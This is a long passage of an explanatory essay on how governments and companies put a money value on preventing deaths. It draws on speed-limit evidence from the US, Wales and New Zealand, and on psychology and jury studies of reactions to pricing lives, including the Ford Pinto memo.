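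Counting a Kenyan's life as worth a seventh of a Canadian's outrages many people, and whether they are right depends a lot on who pays for safety. If Kenya's own government had to spend up to $7 million to prevent each road death, it would soon have nothing left for clinics that could save far more people with the same money. The low value sadly reflects how little the government has to spend, and outsiders don't help Kenyans by telling them to ignore that. But if a company from a rich country uses the low value to decide how much to spend on safety at a dam it is building in Kenya, it can justify saving money by exposing poorer people to dangers it would have to remove at home. The workers might accept this because they are poor, but that hardly makes it fair.

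American agencies use the same money value for the deaths of rich and poor Americans, although rich people would pay more for the same reduction in risk. The OECD also allows a common value across several countries, for example within the European Union, so that similar deaths get similar weight.

### The old and the very young

Estimates based on wages also vary with age. In *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, Aldy and Viscusi estimated that American workers' VSL in 2000 was $3.7 million at ages 18 to 24, $9.7 million at 35 to 44, and $3.4 million at 55 to 62. The youngest workers had the most years left to live but not the highest VSL, perhaps because they had less money and fewer dependants. When Aldy and Viscusi adjusted for differences between generations, VSL varied less with age and peaked at $7.8 million at 46.

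Some analysts prefer to value each year of life. *Annexe 5* (2020) to HSE's scoping study explains that they usually derive this figure from the value of a whole life. The simplest method divides a British value of £2.5 million by an average of forty remaining years to get £62,500 a year, so preventing the death of someone with eight years left would be worth £500,000. Valuing years is useful for assessing a measure that gives many people a few extra months. But this method assumes that a year is worth the same at every age, whereas Aldy and Viscusi found that the value per year rises towards middle age and then falls. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to give old people a lower value in 2003, the public stopped it. The OECD recommends against adjusting for age.

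Putting a money value on preventing a child's death is harder, because children have no wages. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission noted this in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), adding that children don't control money and may not understand the question. It used surveys instead and decided to value children at twice the adult figure. The commissioners voted three to two (Federal Register, 2024). Trumka, who was in the majority, wrote in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value* that he expected every agency that protects children to follow.

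The policy lasted less than two years. The commission withdrew it in February 2026, and CPSC (2026) accused the previous leadership of "double-counting the lives of children". Politics clearly played a part, but critics also had a real scientific objection. According to the notice of withdrawal (Federal Register, 2026), they had pointed out that the doubling relied on five articles from only four surveys, which one critic called "a very slim empirical foundation". Viscusi, who does not object to putting a money value on lives, had told the commission in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the doubling, according to the same notice.

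Returning to the adult value doesn't solve the problem, because no wage study supports that figure for a six-year-old either. If a regulator started from $14.2 million, a cot safety rule that cost $20 million per death prevented would pass only if the regulator doubled the value for children. Four surveys aren't enough to settle which value is right. A regulator could defend equal treatment as a moral rule, which would be easier to justify than presenting it as a finding about what parents would pay.

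### Drivers and citizens

Kelman predicted that people would want their government to be more careful with life than they are themselves, but for a long time nobody tested this. *Value of Time a citizen perspective* noted that the debate had relied on thought experiments and value judgements, with no evidence on whether people's values as citizens differ from their values as consumers.

In the usual experiment, drivers choose between a faster and a safer route for their own journey. Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, compared such choices with those people make when they judge road projects as citizens. People gave safety more weight relative to travel time as citizens than as drivers.

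*The consumer-citizen duality*, by Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, lists ten reasons for the difference, and how far officials should follow the citizens depends on which of them apply. In the crash barrier example, one reason may be that drivers and citizens see the same risk differently. A driver sees a one-in-40-million chance per trip that the barrier will save their life, which almost anyone would treat as zero. A citizen sees two lives saved over twenty years, which is a more accurate picture of what the risk adds up to. Drivers may also think they are too skilful to need a barrier. Most drivers can't be better than most others, so a government that relied on their choices would be basing road design partly on overconfidence.

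Other explanations favour the driver. A citizen can vote for safety while somebody else sits in the slower traffic, and a survey respondent can look caring without giving anything up. Adding my concern for my neighbour's safety to the neighbour's own also exaggerates the barrier's benefit if my concern for the neighbour's time and money is left out. If I care about my neighbour's welfare as a whole, I should care about the time and taxes the barrier takes from them as well as the danger it removes.

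Researchers can address some of these problems by asking people to divide existing public money between safety and faster journeys. *Altruistic preferences in the Willingness to Allocate Public Budget approach* (Randsdorp, 2020) studies this method. Rich and poor respondents have the same amount to allocate, and money spent on an extra barrier is not available for anything else. The method can rank projects within the budget, but it can't determine how large the budget should be.

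Butters, Calfee and Ippolito had asked Kelman how anyone would find out what citizens want, if not from their own choices. Mouter and colleagues offer a workable answer, which is to ask people as citizens. Their results show that willingness to pay measures how people trade off their own small risks, not that it is useless. A highway department that uses it to weigh travel time against safety is following the preferences its residents have as drivers, and may be building faster and deadlier roads than those residents would choose as citizens.

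## What speed limits show about the price people accept

Speed limits, unlike survey answers, are real choices between travel time and safety. A higher limit shortens trips but usually causes more deaths. Norcross relied on such choices when he argued that most people already trade lives for convenience. If the public has accepted that trade, comparing the time saved with the extra deaths should show how much time people accept in exchange for each extra death.

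### From 55 to 65 miles per hour

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside towns, and forty states soon did. Two economists, Ashenfelter and Greenstone, treated the change as an experiment in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2002). They had usable data for 21 of those states and for the seven that kept the old limit. They compared the rural interstates where the limit rose with similar fast roads in the same state, where it was still 55, and with rural interstates in the seven other states. A hard winter would affect all of a state's fast roads, so it couldn't easily explain a jump in deaths on rural interstates alone.

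In the raw data, speed and deaths were almost unrelated, because drivers slow down in snow and at roadworks, so traffic is often slowest where conditions are worst. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore looked only at the change in speed that came from the new limit. Traffic sped up by about 2 mph, or 3.5%, and the death rate rose by roughly 35%. (The increase in speed is 2.5 mph in the published version.) Average speeds presumably changed so little because many drivers had already been breaking the old limit.

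Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. The figures behind this are in a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). Between 1982 and 1986, drivers in the states that later raised their limits spent 6.122 billion hours on rural interstates, and 5,187 people died there. That is one death for every 1.18 million hours. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that each 1% rise in deaths came with a fall in driving time of between 0.099% and 0.113%, depending on which roads they included. Taking the midpoint:

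hours saved per extra death = 1.18 million × 0.106 ≈ 125,000

value of the time saved per extra death = 125,000 × $12.33 ≈ $1.54 million

The $12.33 is the average hourly wage in those states, in 1997 dollars.

The trade can also be judged in time rather than money. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that the higher limit saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, or about 21 years of one person's waking time. They counted each car's hours once, but cars carried about 1.7 people on average, so the people inside saved about 36 years of waking time for each life lost. In Graham and Vaupel's figures, the average road victim lost 41 years. The higher limit therefore took slightly more time from people than it saved, even if every hour of driving is counted as an hour of life lost.

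Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat $1.54 million as an upper bound. If someone sells a bicycle for $300, it was worth no more than $300 to them, and it may have been worth much less. Similarly, a state that accepted one more death in return for $1.54 million worth of time must have valued preventing that death at $1.54 million or less. States that would have gained less time per death had more reason to keep the old limit. *Revisiting highway speed limits* (Nice, 1995) fits this, as it found that sparsely populated states with long distances to cover were more likely to raise the limit.

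In 2025 prices the bound is about $3.1 million, or $5.2 million if passengers' time counts too. Both are far below the official American value of $14.2 million, and at either price the crash barrier isn't worth building.

This reasoning assumes that lawmakers knew about the trade-off and chose what the median voter would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. A widely circulated National Research Council report had estimated in 1984 that the 55 mph limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year, and none of the states later reversed its decision. The report is good evidence that lawmakers could have known about the deaths. The lack of reversals is weaker evidence that voters approved, because drivers notice faster journeys but nobody can tell which crashes the old limit would have prevented.

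The estimate is also much less precise than it looks. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone analysed each state separately, the value ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three of the 21 results were statistically significant. Chance could explain all the differences between states. The weighted average was $1.14 million, but if journals had published only the three significant results, the average would have been $2.31 million. The same publication bias affects wage studies, but here we can see the results that would have gone unpublished.

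A study described in ACCESS Magazine found that the 65 mph limit reduced deaths overall. Police who spent less time enforcing 55 mph on the interstates could do other safety work, and drivers had less reason to speed on side roads to avoid the police. If the study is right, these states saved both time and lives, and their decision implies no price. These shifts in policing and driving would also distort a comparison between roads within a state, because deaths would have fallen on the roads used as the benchmark. But Ashenfelter and Greenstone got nearly the same result from rural interstates alone, so deaths on those roads probably did rise, though the effect on each state's total is less certain.

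### When every driver gains and everyone loses

Ashenfelter and Greenstone weighed time saved only against crash deaths. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, added the other costs of speed, using the speed limit increases of 1987 and 1996 in California, Oregon and Washington. Raising a limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph, crashes by 9 to 15% and fatal crashes by 34 to 60%. Near the affected roads, carbon monoxide in the air rose by 14 to 24%, and the risk of fetal death in the last three months of pregnancy rose by about 9%.

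Van Benthem then calculated the highest VSL at which a government should prefer 65 mph to 55. Above that value, the costs exceed the benefit of the time saved.

| Costs the government counts | Highest VSL that justifies 65 mph (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes | $5.08 million |
| The above, plus injuries and damage | $3.70 million |
| The above, plus fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
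| The above, plus harm to fetuses and infants | $1.96 million |
| The above, plus pollution's effects on adults | $0.87 million |

The Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at about $7.4 million in the same prices. At that value, the higher limit's costs exceeded its benefits even when only crash deaths were counted as costs. The OECD's American average is lower, about $5 million in 2006 prices. At that value, the time saved at 65 mph is worth slightly more than the lives lost in crashes, but less than the deaths and injuries combined.

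The threshold for an individual driver is $6.02 million, higher than any in the table, because drivers bear only part of the cost of their speed. Van Benthem assigned each driver the full cost of a single-car crash that killed someone in the car, half the cost of a two-car crash, and none of the cost of air pollution.

Suppose driving faster saves each driver $3 worth of time a week, but costs that driver $2 in fuel and danger and costs other people $2 in danger and pollution. Each driver gains $1 by speeding up, whatever the others do. But if all of them speed up and the harm falls evenly among them, each also suffers $2 of harm from the others and ends up $1 worse off than if everyone had stayed slow. They could sensibly vote for a lower limit while still driving as fast as the current one allows. People who live beside the road but never use it are harmed and gain nothing.

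The results depend heavily on the value of time, for which van Benthem used the average wage after tax. The transport department's guidelines value personal travel time at 60% of the average wage, which would lower the last threshold in the table to $0.08 million and the driver's own threshold to $2.36 million. Many drivers would then also lose from going faster. Cars have become cleaner, so van Benthem expects that moving from 55 to 65 mph would now do little harm through pollution. Even in 1987, the best limit was probably only a little below 55 mph, because driving slower than that saves little fuel and barely reduces pollution.

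### Wales chooses 20 mph against the total

On 17 September 2023, Welsh ministers lowered the default speed limit on streets with regular lighting from 30 mph to 20 mph, even though their officials had calculated that the costs exceeded the benefits. Councils could make exceptions. Browning (2026) reported in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* that the length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to 13,000 km.

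Highways Magazine reports that in the appraisal, officials expected £1.4 billion in benefits from safer roads and £0.5 billion from more walking and cycling, against £6.4 billion in lost time and £32.5 million to introduce the limit. The net loss was about £4.5 billion over three decades, according to Newswav. Members of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, had access to the appraisal and approved the change by 39 votes to 15 in July 2022, according to *The Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order 2022*, a guide by the campaign group 20's Plenty for Us.

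In the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022), officials explained that they listed the lost time separately so that ministers could decide how much it mattered. The climate change minister, Julie James, declared that she was "satisfied that the benefits justify the likely costs", without stating how much weight she gave to time. The priced benefits alone would justify the costs only if ministers valued time at less than 30% of the standard rate, or safety at more than four times the standard rate.

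Officials expected the limit to add less than a minute to the average trip, but a driver who loses a minute on each of two trips a day loses about 12 hours a year. That is a real loss to one person, so it is hard to defend the decision by calling the delays trivial, even for someone who refuses to add up small losses across different people. Ministers could more plausibly point to benefits that officials hadn't priced, such as friendlier streets, though these would have to be worth £4.5 billion. They also cited a study that put the savings to health and emergency services at up to £92 million a year. That easily covers the cost of introducing the limit, but over thirty years it comes to £2.8 billion, less than half the value of the lost time.

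The limit seems to have made the roads safer. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compared casualties across Britain from spring 2023 to the end of 2024, using four-quarter averages. It combined 20 and 30 mph roads because so many Welsh roads moved from one group to the other.

| | Casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads | Casualties on other roads |
|---|---|---|
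| Wales | −23.8% | +4.4% |
| England | −5.2% | −3.1% |
| Scotland | +3.1% | −6.4% |

The number of people killed or seriously injured on these Welsh roads fell by 11%, or 17.4% after adjusting for changes in how police record injuries. In North Wales, where 94% of roads switched from 30 to 20 mph, casualties fell by 46%, compared with 25% across the country, according to Road Safety GB's *Wales’ default 20mph continues to lead to fall in casualties*.

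The new 20 mph limit cannot account for all of the latest, larger fall in casualties. Police recorded 378 casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads between April and June 2026, 35% fewer than the 584 in the same months of 2023. But according to the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, casualties fell by 20% in the last of those three years both on these roads and on all Welsh roads. The limit was already in force when that year began. By spring 2025, casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads had fallen by about 19% since 2023, so a fifth to a quarter is a safer estimate of the limit's effect than 35%. Peters (2026) notes in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* that statisticians have also queried South Wales Police's injury records. The final official evaluation is due in 2029.

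About 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, the biggest fall for any group of road users, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026). The people who lose time because of the limit are therefore often the same people it makes safer.

Politicians still disagree about the limit. *New 20mph limits* reports that David TC Davies, then the British government's Wales Secretary, used the £4.5 billion figure against it, while the Welsh government questioned the method behind that figure. In September 2026 the party Reform UK called for the limit to be scrapped, citing 1,361 people killed or seriously injured on Welsh roads in 2025, according to Peters (2026) in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*. Deaths had risen by seven in a year to 91, and campaigners accused Reform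 of wrongly blaming the limit, according to Price (2026) in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures*. The campaigners have the better argument, because a total of about 84 expected deaths typically varies by about nine through chance alone, and these figures cover every road in Wales, including fast rural ones. The count of serious injuries also rose partly because one police force changed its recording system.

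### New Zealand raises limits without a total

By contrast, the coalition government that took office in New Zealand in late 2023 required road authorities to reverse, by 1 July 2025, many of the speed limit cuts they had made since January 2020. A 2022 rule had made it easier for authorities to lower limits, as part of a plan to reduce deaths and serious injuries. The coalition thought this rule gave too little weight to travel time. David Seymour, the regulation minister, called it "irrational" to set lower limits without considering their effect on travel times and the economy, Scoop reported.

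Seymour's complaint was fair, because an authority that lowers a limit ought to know how much time people will lose, and the 2022 rule didn't require it to find out. But the government didn't calculate this for its own reversal either. In the impact statement on the Ministry for Regulation (2024) website, transport officials wrote that they couldn't assess the specific costs and benefits for individual roads or the whole country, because they didn't know which limits would rise or how drivers would respond. They expected more crashes wherever traffic sped up. The minister had told them to work towards the government's policy, so they compared it only with leaving the rule alone. A review panel found that the statement only partly met its standards, mainly because it lacked figures on safety and the economy.

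In March 2024 the engineering firm WSP completed a study for the transport agency of roads where speed limits had already fallen. It found nearly 27 fewer deaths and serious injuries a year, and savings from avoided crashes that were generally two to ten times the value of the lost time, according to NZCity. The study became public only later, under the Official Information Act. Part of the improvement may be luck, because authorities often lower a limit after an unusually bad run of crashes. The ratio of savings to lost time also depends on the official value of a life. If WSP used the new value of NZ$12.5 million, a road with a ratio of two would have had a ratio of about 0.8 at the old value of NZ$4.9 million, meaning the lost time was worth more than the savings. On a road with a ratio of ten, the savings would still have been worth well over the lost time.

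About 65% of the people who responded to the consultation supported the reversal, according to Scoop's *Government Delivers Sensible Approach To Speed Limits*. The Ministry of Transport reported that most individuals were in favour, while most road authorities and interest groups were against. But people who choose to respond to a consultation can differ greatly from the public. In the Welsh consultation, 47% supported the 20 mph limit, while 81% did in a representative survey of 1,000 people.

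### Whose price is it?

Applying Ashenfelter and Greenstone's reasoning to Wales gives a minimum value of a life instead of a maximum, because a government that gives up time to save lives must value those lives at least as highly as the time. Taken literally, the results imply that the American states valued a life at a fraction of the official figure and that Wales valued one at more than four times that figure. The two places may really differ that much, but New Zealand moved from encouraging lower limits to reversing them in about two years, after its people elected a new government. They can't have changed their minds about the value of life that quickly.

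A speed limit is therefore better evidence of what a government wants than of how much time its voters would give up for safety. Voters choose a party for its policies on tax and hospitals as well as roads. Polls on whether people support a 20 mph limit or want the old limit back don't measure how many hours they would give up to prevent a death.

Drivers' speeds show only what people will risk for themselves to save time, given how dangerous they think the road is. Van Benthem suggests that American politicians may have given drivers what they wanted. City drivers could use faster rural roads without breathing the extra fumes, so the people who benefited weren't always the ones harmed.

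Van Benthem's other explanation is that nobody had the full figures. Official documents on the higher limits hardly mentioned pollution, and most of the research on its health effects came after 1987. Van Benthem estimates that the 1987 increases caused 17 to 45 additional fetal deaths a year in California. The state's lawmakers can't have accepted those deaths in exchange for quicker journeys, because they didn't know the higher limits would cause them. Carlson's inference from the dams fails for the same reason if nobody had estimated the builders' deaths.

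Crash deaths are different, because estimates were available in 1987 and everyone knows that fast roads kill people. Norcross can reasonably say that the public tolerates some deaths for convenience. But a highway department can't infer from this how many deaths people would accept for each million hours saved, because hardly anyone has seen the two numbers together.

The Welsh decision is the best evidence here of a considered choice, because politicians had estimates of the costs and benefits when they voted. New Zealand may soon produce more such evidence. Road authorities that want to change a limit must now publish the costs and benefits of the change and consult the public for six weeks, according to NZTA's *New speed reviews under the 2024 rule*. Some limits are already coming down again, including those on seven state highways in Canterbury, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Speed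 limits to be lowered on seven Canterbury state highways*. If residents see the expected deaths and delays before they respond, their answers will be much better evidence of the trade-off they accept between the two than how fast they drive.

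## How people respond when a life is openly traded off

Residents who see the expected deaths next to the minutes saved may well give better answers, but some will be furious that an official put the two in one table. Kelman predicted that pricing a life makes people care less about it, so officials who use a VSL, and eventually the public, will become callous. People may instead care about the victims as much as before and just think badly of whoever states the price. Publishing the figure could lead to more deaths if Kelman is right. If people only dislike the official, the main loss is some goodwill, although that can also lead to more deaths if it makes people afraid to do the calculations.

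### The hospital administrator

Psychologists use the term *taboo trade-off* for weighing something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. Weighing one life against another is a *tragic trade-off*. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave 228 people a story about Robert, a manager at a large hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who will die without it, or on better equipment and on salaries that attract talented doctors. Respondents read which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly and easily or only after long and difficult thought. Respondents' ratings of the decision produced an outrage score from 1 to 7.

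| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

In the tragic version, two dying boys need the same liver, and Robert must choose which one to save. Here people were less outraged when he agonised over the decision (an average outrage score of 3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37). Which boy he saved made little difference.

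The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence against pricing than it looks. American road safety regulators valued preventing a death at about $3 million at the time, so a cost-benefit analyst would probably have paid for the transplant too, unless the hospital could save more people with the same money. Respondents may just have thought that Robert made the wrong choice. The top row is better evidence because Johnny gets his liver either way, yet the outrage score more than doubles when the only difference is that Robert hesitates over the money.

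Respondents also said how willing they would be to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. If seeing a life weighed against money made people callous, those who read the taboo version should have been less willing. They were more willing, at 4.88 out of 7 compared with 4.06 for the tragic version, and they were keenest when Robert had thought for a long time about the money. An earlier experiment by the same team found something similar among students from campus political groups. Liberals and conservatives were more eager to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just read a list of things like votes and body organs that people might buy and sell. (Libertarians barely objected to such sales, while socialists disliked some ordinary purchases as well.)

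These results count against the idea that putting a price on a life immediately makes people care less. They are weaker evidence about Kelman's worry, which is partly about habit. Someone who is shocked by the first price may stop reacting after seeing many more, and it is easy to say you would volunteer without doing it.

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. If the hospital's new equipment would save two other children, Robert has to choose between Johnny and those two, which is painful but no longer shameful. An official can reframe the crash barrier decision in the same way by comparing the barrier with the nurses its $20 million could pay for, but this is honest only if the money would really go to nurses. If it would go to a tax cut, the comparison makes the trade-off sound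 nobler than it is.

Some objections also depend on facts that can change. According to Econlib, about nine in ten people Tetlock surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption, so he asked why and changed the proposals to address their reasons. Some opponents relented, for instance once the proposals protected the poor, while others kept objecting. An official who assumes that no objector can be persuaded will overlook those with practical concerns.

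### Helpers who check the cost

People also judge each other for calculating in everyday life. In 2016 the psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues published *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*. Participants could help a stranger at some cost to themselves, and could check the cost before deciding. Other participants then chose how much money to entrust to them, and entrusted more to helpers who hadn't checked. Those helpers were in fact more trustworthy. People also checked less often when they knew that somebody would find out whether they had.

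People have some reason to distrust those who calculate, because a friend who weighs whether to help you may not help when it would take a lot. But the helpers in that experiment spent their own money, whereas a highway engineer spends other people's money on strangers. Most people would distrust a county treasurer who approved every request without asking what it cost.

In another group of experiments, led by the psychologist Jim Everett and published in 2016, participants had less trust in people who would sacrifice one person to save several than in people who refused. During the Covid pandemic, Everett and a large international team ran a follow-up study with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants again distrusted leaders who would harm some people for the greater good, for example by taking ventilators from older patients to give to younger ones. But they trusted leaders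 more if they wanted help to go wherever it would do the most good, even to other countries.

This is encouraging for a department that moves money from a barrier to rumble strips to save more drivers, but less so for a ministry that leaves out safety nets to save each commuter $2. Although both use the same kind of arithmetic, the ministry endangers its own builders for other people's benefit. If the pandemic results carry over to safety policy, people will object much more to that than to the ministry's use of arithmetic.

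### What Ford's memo calculated

The most famous story about callous arithmetic concerns the Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The punitive award was later reduced to $3.5 million.

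Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had told the public that Ford put off cheap improvements for eight years because of an internal cost-benefit analysis that "places a dollar value on human life". The magazine printed the calculation alongside, in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

benefits = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

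costs = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

The heading above these figures shows that they concern a rollover test, which checks whether fuel leaks when a car turns over, not rear-end crashes like the one that killed Gray. WardsAuto, summarising research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, explains that the 12.5 million vehicles were American vehicles in general, not just Pintos, that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, and that it didn't suggest paying off victims as a cheaper alternative to a redesign. The regulators were considering a new safety rule, and Ford was arguing that the rule would cost more than it was worth.

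Accounts differ on where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that Ford took it from typical court awards, while Schwartz found that Ford put a value on life because the regulators did. Schwartz is probably right, since the regulators had published an estimate of $200,725 in 1972, most of it lost earnings. The figure therefore had all the faults of the lost-earnings method. If Ford's other numbers are kept, the change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death, or roughly $5 million in today's prices. The official value is now $14.2 million, so a regulator today who accepted Ford's forecast would easily approve the change.

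The wrong version of the story has persisted. A handout from AGSM, a business school, gives the totals and adds, "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto." Schlossberger (2013), in *The Right to an Unsafe Car*, takes the $11 to be the price of a shield for the Pinto's tank. A review published by the Cato Institute links the calculation to the tank's position at the rear. Even Viscusi, who explains that the memo was about rollovers, then discusses the $11 as though spending it would have prevented the deaths in the Pinto cases.

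None of this clears Ford. In a 1970 test, a Pinto leaked fuel after a barrier struck it from behind at 19.5 mph, and Schlossberger reports that redesigns costing between $1.80 and $15.30 would have made the tank less likely to rupture. The appeal court found substantial evidence that Ford knew of the danger and delayed correcting it to protect its profits. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, the sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) argue from company documents and interviews that there was no single "decision" to sell an unsafe car. On their account, the Pinto resulted from the routine work of separate departments. That would make it a poor example of engineers who stopped caring because they had put a price on lives, since perhaps nobody at Ford ever weighed the whole choice.

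### How jurors treat companies that do the sums

American courts often judge negligence by whether a precaution was worth its burden, so a careful company has to weigh cost against risk. The legal scholar White contrasts this with the appeal court's condemnation of Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A company that weighs cost against risk, as negligence law seems to require, creates evidence that a lawyer can use to make it look heartless.

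Viscusi tested how much such evidence matters by presenting a case to nearly 700 people eligible for jury service. In the case, a carmaker had declined to change an electrical system. The change would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per death. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

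| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No analysis | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $800,000, the court award | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $3 million, the regulators' figure | $10 million |
| Analysis by one engineer, which the company ignored | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made cars safer | $1 million |

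The company that valued lives most highly faced the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's own figure as a starting point and felt they had to go well above it to send a message. The analyses made less difference to whether jurors wanted to punish at all. With no analysis, 85% did, and the explanation in the last row brought this down to 76%, the lowest in either study. (Viscusi's summaries disagree about whether analysis also made awards more common. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, says it did, but the 2015 article reports no such change in the scenarios it describes.)

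In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thinks the result is unsurprising given the uproar over the Pinto, but he repeats the common mistaken account of the Pinto memo. If the mock jurors had heard that account too, the experiment partly measured how widely known it was.

Another weakness of the comparison with no analysis is that the companies differed in what they knew. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk but didn't expect it to be significant, while the companies in the second and third rows had estimated the deaths and gone ahead. Jurors may have been punishing them for knowing, and most people think it worse to endanger someone knowingly than carelessly. An experiment to test whether the price itself provokes people would need a company that estimated ten deaths and rejected the change without putting a dollar value on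 the lives. The gap between $3.5 million and $10 million is better evidence about the price, because both companies had done an analysis and only the figure differed.

The jurors may also have been right about the car, since the change that failed a cost-benefit test at $3 million per death would have passed at $9.1 million, the official value when Viscusi wrote the 2015 article. Their mistake, if they made one, was to be more lenient toward a company that hadn't analyzed the costs and benefits. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less likely to insist on zero risk.

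Jurors in a real trial responded similarly to a General Motors cost analysis. In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that a human death "is really beyond value, subjectively". In 1999 lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo against the company, arguing that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge soon cut to about $1.1 billion. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them". Yet a better estimate of the value of preventing a death would have justified protecting the passengers. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per death, a safer tank was worth about $77 a car, nine times its cost.

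A company could conclude that it should write nothing down, and General Motors may have done so. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars because of faulty ignition switches that had by then caused at least thirteen deaths. The 315-page report of an investigation the company commissioned mentioned no study weighing the cost of safety measures against their benefits. The company told staff to avoid the word "defect", and managers habitually agreed in meetings to action that nobody intended to take, which was known as the "GM nod". Viscusi suspects that fear of juries helped to produce this culture but admits that nobody has established the link. Even a rough calculation would have favoured a recall, since the recall would have cost about $100 million and thirteen deaths valued at $9.1 million each come to $118 million. By January 2015 the administrator of the compensation fund had accepted fifty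 death claims.

So silence is bad for a firm as well as for its customers. The last row of the mock-juror table suggests that a firm would do better to record which other safety measures it considered, which ones it adopted, and how many people it expected them to protect. The firm could still lose a case, but it would have something better to show a jury than a price alone.

Viscusi also wants the law to protect companies that use the government's methods and its value of a statistical life. If the analysis showed that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, the company could show the analysis to the jury, but the victim's lawyers couldn't introduce it. If the measure was worth its cost and the company still left it out, the company would lose this protection. The proposal would remove a perverse penalty for doing the analysis, but it relies on the company's own forecasts. A firm that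 wanted to avoid a repair could predict three deaths instead of ten. Viscusi's stronger version, in which companies file their analyses with the transport department for review, handles this better because someone outside the firm would check the forecast before anyone died.

### Rokia and three million children

None of the jurors became indifferent to the victims. The evidence that numbers reduce compassion comes mostly from studies of charity. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people gave more to a stranger who had lost money when a draw had already picked the stranger than when the draw was still to come. In both cases, the donors knew nothing else about the person.

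Small and Loewenstein published their best-known experiments, with Paul Slovic, in *Sympathy and Callousness* in 2007. Participants had just earned $5 and could give some of it to a children's charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who instead read statistics, including that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43. This is the *identified victim effect*, the same contrast Schelling drew between a sick girl and a sales tax.

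One of the experiments came closer to testing Kelman's prediction. Some participants did a few arithmetic problems before reading about Rokia, while others answered questions about their feelings. The arithmetic group gave her $1.19 on average, and the other group gave $2.34. Calculation seemed to reduce sympathy for one child without increasing sympathy for the millions of others in need. If officials respond the same way, dividing costs by deaths could make them less moved by a grieving family and no more concerned about next year's victims.

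Slovic uses *psychic numbing* to mean that people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. In a 1997 paper, Slovic and three colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The implied value of a life fell from about $1,100 to $100, apparently because people were judging the share of victims saved. A later study found the same tendency in road safety. When the yearly death toll was higher, many people wanted a rule requiring antilock brakes to save more lives before they would support it.

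No participant in these two studies had seen a price on a life, so a VSL can't have caused the numbing. If anything, the results support using one, because a VSL gives the 9,001st expected death the same weight as the first, while people apparently give it less.

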